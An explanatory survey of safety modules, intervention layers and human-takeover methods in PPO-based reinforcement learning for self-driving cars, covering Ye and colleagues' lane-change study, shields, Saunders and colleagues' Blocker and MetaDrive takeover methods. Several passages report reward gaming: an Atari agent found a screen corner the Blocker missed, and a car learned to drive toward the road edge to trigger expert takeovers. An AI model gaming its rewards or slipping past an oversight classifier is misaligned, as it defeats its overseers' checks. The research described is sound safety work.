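# Safety modules and intervention layers in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

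## Why is learning by trial and error dangerous for a car?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts itself to take high-scoring actions more often. Researchers use it to train software for games, robots and, mostly in simulators, self-driving cars. It suits driving because nobody has to write down the right response to every traffic situation. But the program must act before it can learn from the results, and on a road some of those results are collisions.

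Safety modules are components that engineers add to training or control to reduce dangerous behaviour. Some change how the program learns, for example through a penalty for collisions. Others, called intervention layers, can change the program's chosen action before the vehicle carries it out. Much of this work builds on a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

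### A lane change as a decision problem

A car in dense motorway traffic has to leave at an exit 800 metres ahead but is in the wrong lane. In *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built this situation in the traffic simulator SUMO and trained a program to handle it. The car that the program controls is called the ego vehicle.

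At each time step the program receives the state, a description of the situation. Here it consists of 21 numbers. Five give the ego vehicle's position and motion, and four describe each of its neighbours, which are the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes. OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1* defines a state as a complete description and an observation as a partial one. The 21 numbers are strictly an observation, because they do not include what the driver behind intends to do.

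The program then picks one of the six actions that Ye and colleagues allow. The car can keep its lane, change lanes or abort a lane change, and in each case it can adjust its speed to the vehicle ahead in either its own lane or the target lane. After the action, the program receives a reward, a single number that falls with jerky motion, lost time, distance from the target lane and deviation from the desired speed, and drops by 100 for a collision.

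The program should maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the whole drive. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, here 0.99. A collision with a reward of −100 that is 100 steps away therefore adds −100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −37, to the return.

A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the actions, the reward function, the starting conditions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. PPO is model-free, which means it learns from what happened when the car took an action, without predicting where the action will lead or using the transition probabilities directly.

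A policy is the function that maps the state to an action or, in PPO, to a probability for each action. Two further functions measure how well a policy does. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the car keeps following its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the car first takes action a, whatever the policy prefers, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

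A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the car is next to a half-open gap and its expected return is −40. Moving over at once gives an average return of −55, because some attempts end in a collision with the vehicle behind. The advantage of moving over is therefore −15 (all numbers here are invented).

### How PPO changes the policy

A policy-gradient method makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. It moves the parameters θ of the policy network in the direction

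g = average over the data of [ ∇θ log πθ(a | s) × Â ]

where πθ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇θ gives the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and the hat on Â marks an estimate of the advantage.

Collecting data is slow, so it is tempting to take many such steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues warn that this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, through the ratio

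r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximises the clipped objective

L = average over the data of min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. Ye and colleagues used the common setting ε = 0.2.

Training runs in rounds. The program drives with the current policy for a fixed number of steps (512 in the lane-change study), estimates the advantage of every action it took, and makes several passes over the data to raise L. Then it discards the data and drives again with the new policy.

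Suppose an action had probability 0.20 when the car collected the data and has probability 0.30 now, so r = 1.5. If its advantage is +10, the unclipped term is 15 and the clipped term is 12. The minimum is 12 and stays there however far the probability rises, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −10, the two terms are −15 and −12, and the minimum is −15. Clipping has no effect in this case, so the objective pushes the bad action's probability back down at full strength. The push stops once the probability falls below 80 percent of its original value, where the term stays at −8.

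Clipping improved results when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large changes. The second average was negative because of a very low score on one task.

Clipping is a loose limit even on how much the policy changes. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that it removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not bound how far it moves. For a single sample with positive advantage, any ratio from 1 + ε upward scores equally well. The implementation in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide therefore also stops the passes early when the new policy has drifted too far from the old one on average.

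The "proximal" in proximal policy optimization refers to the distance between two policies, and the formula would be the same if the policy controlled a walking robot. A policy that hits the vehicle behind it in one lane change out of five can improve its travel time through small updates and still keep hitting it. Collisions affect the objective only through the advantage estimates, which are calculated from drives that have already taken place.

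### Why exploration causes crashes

PPO explores by sampling actions from its own policy, which usually becomes less random as training goes on. An untrained network typically gives the six actions roughly equal probabilities. Two of the six start a lane change immediately, so at each step the car has about a one in three chance of starting to change lanes, even if a lorry is alongside.

A policy that acts less randomly after training can still be unsafe. If it has a 0.001 probability of choosing a dangerous action at each of 512 steps, the car has about a 40 percent chance of taking that action at least once.

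When Ye and colleagues trained their system, the collision rate peaked early and then fell from 20 percent to 2 percent. The system already included a module that replaced actions it classed as catastrophic, so PPO without the module would presumably have crashed more.

Raising the penalty for a collision does not remove the problem. Until the first collision, the car receives the same rewards, and so makes the same updates, whether the penalty is 100 points or a million. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that, without prior knowledge, a model-free program avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Neural networks generalise, so a car that was penalised for cutting in front of a van may also avoid cutting in front of a bus. It is harder to say whether it would avoid cutting in front of a motorcycle, and the size of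 the penalty is not enough to determine this.

Designers can penalize the car before it collides with anything. Ye and colleagues add a near-collision penalty when another vehicle is within 10 metres, equal to −1/(d + 0.1), where d is the distance along the road. The penalty is about −0.1 at 10 metres and −10 at zero. This lets the car learn from a close call, but it still has to experience one, and designers have to know beforehand that distance is what they should measure.

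A car also rarely learns to avoid a dangerous action from one crash. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous lane change a probability of 0.30, and each round of PPO training lowers that to 80 percent of its previous value, where clipping removes the incentive to go further. The probability then takes 16 rounds to fall below 0.01, though the true number may well be smaller because real updates can overshoot that limit. PPO discards its data after each round, so the car would keep taking the action, or one like it, during training. It may also forget what it learned. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, programs that received very large penalties, but whose actions nobody blocked, never entirely stopped causing catastrophes.

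### Catastrophic actions and merely poor ones

Saunders and colleagues, who ran experiments in which a human overseer could block a program's actions, define a "catastrophic action" as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. In their example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian. In the lane-change problem, steering into an occupied lane is catastrophic, while waiting too long and missing the exit is only a poor outcome.

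A reward function blurs this distinction because it scores delays and collisions on one scale. For example, with a penalty of 1 point for every step in the wrong lane and γ = 0.99, the discounted total over 512 steps is 99.4 points, almost the same as the penalty for a collision. If a collision ends the drive and stops the deductions, a program that maximises return gains almost nothing by waiting instead of crashing immediately. Designers can choose better weights, but as long as safety is one term in a sum, some amount of delay will outweigh a crash.

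Catastrophes also differ in how late the car can still prevent them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction just before it would happen is enough to prevent it. For example, if the car is changing lanes and a vehicle from a third lane heads for the same gap, the car can avoid a collision by aborting the lane change. Ye and colleagues included an abort action in their study for this purpose.

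Other catastrophes result from actions taken many steps earlier. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, with the study's maximum braking of 4.5 metres per second squared, needs 69 metres to stop. If a stationary queue comes into view 50 metres ahead and the neighbouring lane is full, no available action prevents the impact. The car's mistake was driving too fast earlier, when the road still looked clear; at 21 metres per second it could have stopped in time. A safety module that examines only the next instant will catch the first kind of error and miss this one. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments but note that driving involves both kinds.

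### Safety during training and safety in use

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish the safety of the finished policy from safety while the robot is still learning. A car trained in a simulator can crash thousands of times without harming anyone, so only the finished policy needs to be safe. If the car keeps learning on a public road, any exploratory action can cause a real collision, and safety during training becomes as important as safety in use.

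Much of the training can be done safely in simulation, but Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve humans. A lane change in dense traffic, for example, depends on whether the driver behind will yield. Good performance in training is also weak evidence of how a policy will handle unfamiliar situations. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that learned policies struggle with states unlike those they trained on, even when the designer specified the reward correctly.

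### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Claims that a method is "safe" vary greatly in strength, and Brunke and colleagues sort them into three levels. To define these levels, let c be a number that is at most zero when the car respects a safety rule. If the rule is that the gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least 5 metres, c is 5 minus the gap in metres.

A soft guarantee only encourages the car to keep the rule. The designer may permit violations and charge a penalty for them, or may limit the expected total over a drive:

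E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(N−1) ] ≤ d

where N is the number of steps and d is a budget. In this version c is often a count, for example 1 for each collision. With d = 0.01, a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred satisfies the condition perfectly.

A probabilistic guarantee requires the car to keep the rule at each step with at least a stated probability p:

Pr( c ≤ 0 ) ≥ p

The risk of a violation accumulates over the many steps of a drive. If the probability p of avoiding a violation at each step is 0.9999, and violations at different steps are independent, about one in twenty drives of 512 steps will contain a violation.

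A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at every step. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run and a hard constraint requires that it never hit a pedestrian. A vehicle can have both kinds of constraint. Its engine and brakes obey hard limits anyway, while its distance to other vehicles may be limited only by a soft constraint.

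The hard level is clearly preferable for collisions, but it is also the hardest to achieve. Krasowski and colleagues stress that it requires a model covering everything relevant to safety about the vehicle and its surroundings, including the uncertainty in both. In practice, researchers often also weaken the rule by excluding unavoidable collisions caused by other road users. The guarantee is then that the car will never be at fault in a collision, provided the model's assumptions hold.

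Soft methods are popular largely because they need no model. However, they let the car try anything, especially early in training.

### Where safety can enter

A designer can intervene at four places between the learning algorithm and the wheels:

- In the reward, by subtracting points for collisions and close calls. This gives a soft guarantee at best.
- In a constraint on training, by counting violations as a cost separate from the reward and looking for the best policy whose expected total cost stays within a budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and its guarantee is soft as well.
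- In the choice of action, by removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses. This is masking.
- In a check before execution. The policy proposes an action, and an intervention layer tests it. If the action fails, the layer substitutes a safe one (replacement) or the nearest safe one (projection).

Masking and checks before execution can give a hard guarantee, but only if the test never passes an unsafe action and a safe alternative always exists. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter at execution. Ye and colleagues had already built a similar system for lane changes, with a collision penalty in the reward and a module that replaces actions before the car executes them. However, their module only reduces the chance of a catastrophic action.

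## How does an intervention module work inside PPO training?

The 2020 lane-change system by Ye and colleagues has the parts that most later systems share: a PPO policy, a reward with safety terms, and a module that can overrule the policy. The policy makes high-level decisions, such as starting a lane change, and a low-level controller turns each decision into steering and acceleration. The module checks each decision before the controller receives it.

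### State, actions and reward

The 21 state variables cover position, speed and acceleration for the ego vehicle and its four neighbours, but include lateral speed only for the ego vehicle. A single set of readings can therefore show that a neighbouring van is close to the lane marking but not that it is drifting across it. The state covers only two lanes, so a vehicle in a third lane does not appear until it moves into one of them.

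Each of the six actions combines a lateral command (keep the lane, change lanes or abort) with a choice of which leader to follow. The car can abort at any point during a lane change. If it keeps its lane but follows the leader in the target lane, it can line up with a gap before moving over.

The low-level controller follows a lead vehicle using a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The system can therefore avoid some rear-end collisions before the policy has learned anything. However, each action specifies only one leader. If the car adapts its speed to the leader in the target lane while it is still in its own lane, it may close in on the vehicle directly in front, so an action can be dangerous even without steering.

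The reward has three parts:

R_comfort = −α × (lateral jerk)² − β × (longitudinal jerk)²

R_efficiency = −w_t × δt − w_l × |x − x*| − w_s × |v − v*|

R_safety = R_collision + R_p

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and squaring it penalizes one violent movement more than several gentle ones. In the efficiency term, t is the elapsed time, x and x* are the lateral positions of the car and the target lane, and v and v* are the car's actual and desired speeds. R_collision is −100 for a collision or a smaller penalty for a near-collision. R_p is the penalty the module adds when it overrides the policy. The other symbols are weights, whose values Ye and colleagues do not report.

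The lateral command determines which vehicle can trigger the near-collision penalty. During a lane change, it is the nearer of the leader and the follower in the target lane. When the car aborts the change, it is the nearer of the leader and the follower in the original lane. For lane keeping, the published formula uses the leader in the target lane but lists it under the current lane, which is probably a misprint.

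This penalty is weak over most of its 10-metre range and reaches only 0.9 points at 1 metre. It also ignores speed, so the penalty for a car 8 metres behind the ego vehicle is the same whether that car is keeping pace or closing at 10 metres per second. The module is the only part of the system that can stop a decision before the car acts on it.

### The training loop with action replacement

Ye and colleagues describe the module in two sentences. It labels the action from the policy network as "catastrophic" or "safe", and it can replace a catastrophic action with a safer one and return a negative reward. They cite the human-oversight experiments of Saunders and colleagues as the source of the idea. Put together with PPO, the procedure runs as follows:

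1. The simulator sends the 21 state variables to the policy network.
2. The network computes a probability for each of the six actions, and the program samples one. This is the proposed action.
3. The module labels the proposed action as safe or catastrophic.
4. If the label is "safe", the proposed action goes to the controller unchanged. If it is "catastrophic", the module sends a safer action instead. Whatever the controller receives is the executed action.
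5. The controller carries out the executed action, and the simulator moves all vehicles forward by one time step.
6. The program adds up the comfort, efficiency and safety rewards. If the module replaced the action, the sum includes the penalty R_p.
7. The program stores the state, the action, its probability under the current policy, and the reward.
8. After 512 steps, the program estimates the advantage of each stored action. It then makes ten passes over the data in batches of 64, raising PPO's clipped objective and training the value function to predict returns more accurately.
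9. The program discards the data and returns to step 1 with the updated policy.

Suppose a van is alongside and the policy proposes a lane change. The module rejects it, and the car keeps its lane. The car is safe for this step, but the policy is just as likely to propose the same lane change next time. Only step 8 changes the policy, and the penalty tends to make that proposal less likely.

The advantage estimate in step 8 starts from the one-step error

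δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. The error is positive if the step turned out better than the value function predicted. Say the expected return was −40 before the step and is −39 after it, and the ordinary reward for the step was −1. With γ = 0.99, δ is +0.39. Nothing bad happened, because the car stayed in its lane, so the step looks slightly better than average. With a module penalty of −10, δ becomes −9.61 (all these numbers are invented). If the program stores the penalty with the proposed action, PPO makes that lane change less probable. Storing the executed action instead would have a different effect, and Ye and colleagues do not specify which they stored.

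The penalty also reaches earlier decisions. Ye and colleagues add up the errors of all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ × λ per step:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

With γ set to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, an error ten steps later is weighted at 54 percent, and one 50 steps later at about 5 percent. PPO can therefore learn to avoid pulling up beside the van, but it gets little information about choices made much earlier.

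If the penalty is close to zero, the policy has little reason to stop proposing dangerous lane changes, since the module blocks them anyway. If it is very large, the policy may learn to stay in its lane and miss the exit, particularly if the module also rejects many manoeuvres that would have gone well.

### The results from 2020

During training, the collision rate fell to 2 percent and the success rate rose to 95 percent. Ye and colleagues measured both over 10 runs of 512 steps. A success meant the car reached the target lane before the exit without a collision. Collisions included both rear-end and side impacts.

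Ye and colleagues then tested the trained policy, with the module still active, over 50 runs of 1,024 steps. They compared it with two rule-based drivers that used the same actions in the same traffic. One rule was based on the gap to other vehicles, and the other on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. They tuned each rule's threshold and reported its best performance.

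| Driver | Collisions | Successes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the module | 0.50% | 99.15% | 0.35% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 6.31% | 92.62% | 1.07% |
| Gap rule, 10 metres | 7.14% | 90.51% | 2.35% |

The last column is 100 minus the other two, assuming both rates have the same denominator. The rule-based drivers seem to have failed mostly by crashing and only occasionally by missing the exit. When Ye and colleagues required a larger gap, the collision rate could fall to zero, but the success rate dropped below 70 percent.

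In 2020 this was a promising result for dense simulated traffic, because the learned driver beat both rules on safety and success. However, the number of collisions behind the 0.50 percent rate is unclear. The rate cannot be the share of runs that contained a collision, since one collision in 50 runs would be 2 percent. It may be the share of lane-change attempts that ended in a collision, since a run of 1,024 steps may include several attempts, but Ye and colleagues do not report how many there were. The rate could mean one collision in 200 attempts or ten in 2,000, and one in 200 would be much weaker evidence.

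### How much did the module contribute?

The 2020 results do not show how much the module reduces collisions, because Ye and colleagues never ran PPO without it. They compared PPO with the module to rule-based drivers that apparently had no module, so the difference in results could come from the learned driving, the module, or both. The published table is equally consistent with PPO alone having a collision rate of 0.6 percent, in which case the module did almost nothing, or 5 percent, in which case it prevented nine out of ten collisions.

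Because the module acts during both training and testing, one extra run would not be enough to separate its effects. Researchers would have to train one policy with the module and another without it, then test each with the module switched on and off. If the policy trained with the module still drove well without it, training with the module would have helped the policy learn to drive well. Frequent crashes would mean that the module had been preventing collisions that the policy's own actions would have caused.

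Ye and colleagues do not report the intervention rate, the share of steps at which their module changed the action. This rate is easy to record and would have helped show how much of the driving the module did. In a run of 1,024 steps, a rate of 0.1 percent means about one correction, while a rate of 20 percent means about 205, with the module doing a substantial part of the driving. The collision rate could be 0.50 percent in both cases. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, a 2026 lane-changing study, warns that frequent intervention can make a learned policy depend too heavily on the external controller. Its system reduces the controller's involvement as the policy becomes safer.

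They also do not define "catastrophic". The module might use a distance threshold, a time to collision, or a classifier trained on human judgements, and each would reject different actions. Nor do they explain how the module picks the safer action or how large the penalty R_p is. Without these details, other researchers cannot rebuild the system or explain the collisions that remained. The module may have labelled a dangerous action as safe, its replacement action may have led to a crash, or it may have been too late for any available action to help.

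### Later experiments with and without a module

In *Towards safe reinforcement learning-based traffic control via safety-layer action correction*, Liu and Mihaylova (2026) compare a safety layer that corrects actions during exploration with a baseline of PPO with reward shaping, which subtracts points for violations but lets the car commit them. The 2020 study lacked this comparison. Like Ye and colleagues, they used PPO in SUMO, with automated and human-driven vehicles sharing the road. They report zero constraint violations with the layer and competitive training performance.

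This comparison is more informative about the layer than one with a rule-based driver, because both versions learn with PPO. It also covers safety during training, when penalties are weakest. But a layer should achieve zero violations if it enforces the same constraint that the researchers use to count violations. The result confirms that the layer worked as designed in the simulator. How far it applies to collisions depends on how well the constraint captures them.

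Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, come closer to isolating the module, and they state their rule. Their car must leave a lane of mixed traffic and join the back of a platoon, a line of automated cars that travel close together. Every half second, the policy either changes lanes or picks one of five accelerations. One version's reward penalises manoeuvres with a short time to collision. Another version omits this penalty, and another replaces it with an external shield. The shield permits a lane change only if the time to collision is at least 2 seconds for the vehicles ahead and behind in the platoon lane. For speed changes in the original lane, the minimum is 1 second.

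PPO with the penalty succeeded in more than 97.5 percent of attempts and collided in fewer than 1 percent at every traffic level. Removing the penalty raised collision rates in most cases. Yin and colleagues also tested PPO with the shield in place of the penalty, at four traffic levels, all with a crowded platoon lane. It collided in 0.0 to 0.1 percent of attempts and succeeded in 94.4 to 96.9 percent. The car abandoned 2.8 to 5.2 percent of attempts, including some risky ones that would have succeeded.

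So the shield lowered PPO's success rate by about one to three percentage points relative to the penalty, and removed nearly all of the few collisions that remained. Yin and colleagues also tested the shield on two value-based algorithms, which estimate the value of each action and usually pick the action with the highest value. Both had a collision rate of 0.0 percent, with success rates from 91.6 to 97.1 percent. Since all three algorithms had almost no collisions with the same shield, the shield is probably the main reason, and the quality of the policy mainly affects how often the car completes the manoeuvre. Yin and colleagues appear to have added the shield after training, so their experiment does not show what PPO learns while a module is correcting it.

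*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports the largest reductions in collisions. Tomashevskiy trained PPO on a motorway merge in highway-env, a lightweight driving simulator, and ran it with and without a safety filter, using three random seeds. The filter estimates current traffic conditions, such as density and how aggressive other drivers are, and forecasts how much clearance the car will have. In stable traffic, the filter reduced the collision rate from 5.44 to 0.21 percent. When traffic conditions changed in about three drives out of ten, the collision rate rose to 16.21 percent without the filter but stayed at 0.21 percent with it. PPO's reward was slightly higher with the filter in both cases.

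The collision rate depended heavily on what the filter checked. Averaged over PPO and a value-based algorithm, the rate in the changing traffic was 17.52 percent with no filter, 6.72 percent with a fixed safety constraint, and 0.21 percent with the full method. The fixed constraint therefore left more than a third of the collisions.

It is unclear whether the PPO policy was still driving. In Tomashevskiy's procedure, the filter generates its own candidate manoeuvres, discards those with too little predicted clearance, and executes the one that scores best on progress and smoothness. If none passes, the car falls back on a conservative action such as braking in its lane. No step uses an action that the policy proposed, so the filter may be a planner that replaces the policy most of the time. An intervention rate would show whether it is, but Tomashevskiy leaves that measurement to future work.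 The preprint's collision rates are also inconsistent. Its summary table gives 1.88 percent for merging with the filter on, but none of the detailed merging results with the filter exceeds 0.95 percent.

An intervention module can also fail to reduce collisions. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of PPO in the urban driving simulator CARLA, again with three seeds. Plain PPO had a collision rate of 0.262. A version that overrides imminent unsafe actions with a preset response, such as hard braking, had a rate of 0.408, and the car covered about a third of the distance. The paper calls this version PPO-Mask, but it replaces actions after the policy has chosen them. Another version, with a shield, had a rate of 0.267, about the same as plain PPO.

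Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result of the override to sudden stops, which left the car stuck and led to more collisions. A car that stops abruptly in moving traffic endangers the vehicles behind it, even though braking is often the obvious safe choice. These results call for caution because training lasted only 100,000 steps and plain PPO completed about 1 percent of its route, so none of them come from a competent driver. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a different method, so they had less reason to tune the versions they compared it with. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that a filter for risky lane changes raised PPO's reward but did not lower its collision rate. Their preprint is weak evidence because its conclusion describes a different planner from the one they tested.

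A module can also slow learning, because it keeps the policy from taking actions that might have earned a high reward. In the tests of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which did not involve driving, PPO with a model-based shield stayed safe throughout training and testing. It needed slightly more steps than plain PPO to reach its final performance in most tasks, and many more in a bridge-crossing task where the safety requirement ruled out much of what the program could do.

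Nearly all these modules, including the one in the 2020 system, make a new decision at every time step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) instead applies a shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, before the vehicle begins them. The experiments used PPO on two simplified road maps with ten seeds. Shielding whole manoeuvres was significantly safer than shielding single actions on the map where pedestrians made one road dangerous.

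## Can human takeovers teach a car which actions to avoid?

In the Atari experiments that inspired Ye and colleagues' module, Saunders and colleagues had a person block a program's catastrophic actions as it learned to play. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then replaced the person. In later work on driving, the supervisor briefly takes the wheel, and the car learns from both the interruption and the supervisor's driving.

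### Handing the watch to a classifier

Like the module in the lane-change system, the person replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the program received a penalty instead of the reward. The computer stored every state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person had blocked the action.

Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, which they call the Blocker, on these labels to predict which actions the person would block and to imitate the replacements. The person can leave once the Blocker performs well on held-out labelled examples. The Blocker stays permanently, because the program may keep proposing catastrophic actions long after it has mastered the game. The scheme works with any learning algorithm. The experiments used A3C, a policy-gradient method, and Double DQN, a value-based one, but not PPO.

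The human phase lasted 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so the person could keep up. The program then trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed under the Blocker. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose events to count as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

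Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell with oversight from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. A car that made ten decisions a second and failed at that lower rate would crash about every 17 minutes.

The Pong Blocker also worked for programs it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by a Double DQN program, and by an A3C program that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This suggests engineers could reuse one Blocker while they try out different policies. But the rule in Pong concerns the position of a single object, so it is more like "stay off the verge" than "do not cut in front of a driver who will not yield".

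### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose it scores a dangerous lane change at 0.3 and a tight but safe one at 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 allows both, while a threshold of 0.1 blocks both, so the car can't change lanes in traffic to reach its exit. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the program can learn the task.

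A threshold chosen this way suits the situations in the training data, but the program later reaches others. A known loophole in Road Runner lets a player score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. After 16 million frames, however, the program began running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and staying there until the Coyote killed it. The Blocker did not prevent these deaths, presumably because its training data contained few such frames, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

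The program tried actions at random, and because dying in the corner raised its score, the learning algorithm made it more frequent, without any intent to deceive. The same could happen on a road. If a classifier underrated the danger of cutting in front of motorcycles, and cutting in saved time, training would push the policy towards cutting in front of motorcycles rather than cars, because the classifier would block the manoeuvre in front of cars.

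The Blocker failed partly because some of its training labels were wrong. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong decisions by the person had apparently caused most of the deaths, and these errors showed up only after millions of frames.

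### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time C that a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

That figure was low because the untrained program kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with a program that avoided the zone this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

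This is a problem for driving because engineers who want few crashes would begin with a competent policy, which seldom gives the person anything to block. Saunders and colleagues suggest using programs that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation. They also suggest calling the person only when the program nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, provided that the calling mechanism never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

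### Taking the wheel in MetaDrive

Most takeover methods for cars have been developed in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that generates any number of road maps with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The policy controls steering and acceleration directly, and each collision adds 1 to a cost. Researchers train the policy on one set of maps and test it on another. During training, a supervisor can take control and drive the car out of danger. Unlike the Atari programs, which always ran with the Blocker, the policy is tested without its supervisor, so success depends on what it has learned.

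*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a trained policy, the "expert", as the supervisor in its main experiments. Under its method, EGPO, the car carries out its own action if the expert's probability density for that action is at least η. Otherwise the expert drives. The car learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from stored actions that another driver chose. In states where the expert took over, training lowers the estimated value of the car's own actions and raises that of the expert's. The car also receives the ordinary driving reward.

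A third signal penalizes the car for takeovers, and the penalty increases when there are too many. When Peng and colleagues removed this penalty, the car learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, because the expert then took over and earned the reward. When tested without the expert, the car never reached its destination.

With the takeover penalty, EGPO reached the destination in 85 percent of test drives after about 200,000 training steps, or 11 hours of driving. The expert succeeded in 86 percent, and PPO with a collision penalty in 41 percent. EGPO had almost no collisions during training. However, the expert was itself a PPO policy, trained at length under a limit on collisions, and EGPO's count excludes the collisions the expert had during that training.

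Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk during training:

expected failures ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × ( 1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ) )

Here ε bounds the chance that the expert's own action is unsafe in any state, and K is the largest size of the set of actions that the switch accepts. The discount factor γ applies to failures as well as rewards. With γ = 0.99 and invented values of ε = 0.0001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 0.01 for the expert driving alone and 1.2 for the supervised car. A safer expert and a stricter switch reduce the limit, but it may still be too loose to provide much assurance of safety. The proof also assumes that the density of the car's policy never exceeds 1, which a policy concentrated on a narrow range of steering angles would violate.

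In a small trial on a single map, with a person acting as the expert, EGPO reached 90 percent success after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of about 6.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, a method that trains a car under human supervision without a driving reward. The supervisor sits at a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over. HACO learns a substitute value function that gives the person's action a higher value than the action the car proposed at the same moment. It also encourages varied actions wherever the person does not object, and penalizes the car for causing takeovers. The trained cars drove more cautiously than cars trained on reward, often yielding at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

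*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents proxy value propagation (PVP), which simplifies the training signal. PVP sets the value of the person's action to +1 and that of the rejected action to −1, then spreads these values to earlier steps as ordinary value learning spreads rewards. If the +1 were a reward instead, the car would earn it during every takeover and would learn to drive badly so that the person would take over. PVP runs on TD3, another off-policy algorithm. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the same labels with a version of SAC to train a physical vehicle.

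*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents predictive preference learning (PPL), the fastest of these methods in MetaDrive. Once a second, the screen shows where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its proposed action. The person takes over if the predicted path ends in a crash. PPL trains the policy to imitate the person's action, and also to prefer it to the proposed action in the first four predicted states, which the car never reached. Extending the preference further ahead made results worse, because the person's correction may no longer be right half a second later.

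| Method | Learns from | Supervisor's share | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, human trial | Reward and takeovers | Small part of 15,000 steps | 6 | 0.4 | 90% (one map) |
| HACO | Takeovers | 8,316 of 30,000 steps, 50 minutes in all | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| PVP | Takeovers | 14,600 of 40,000 steps, about an hour | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
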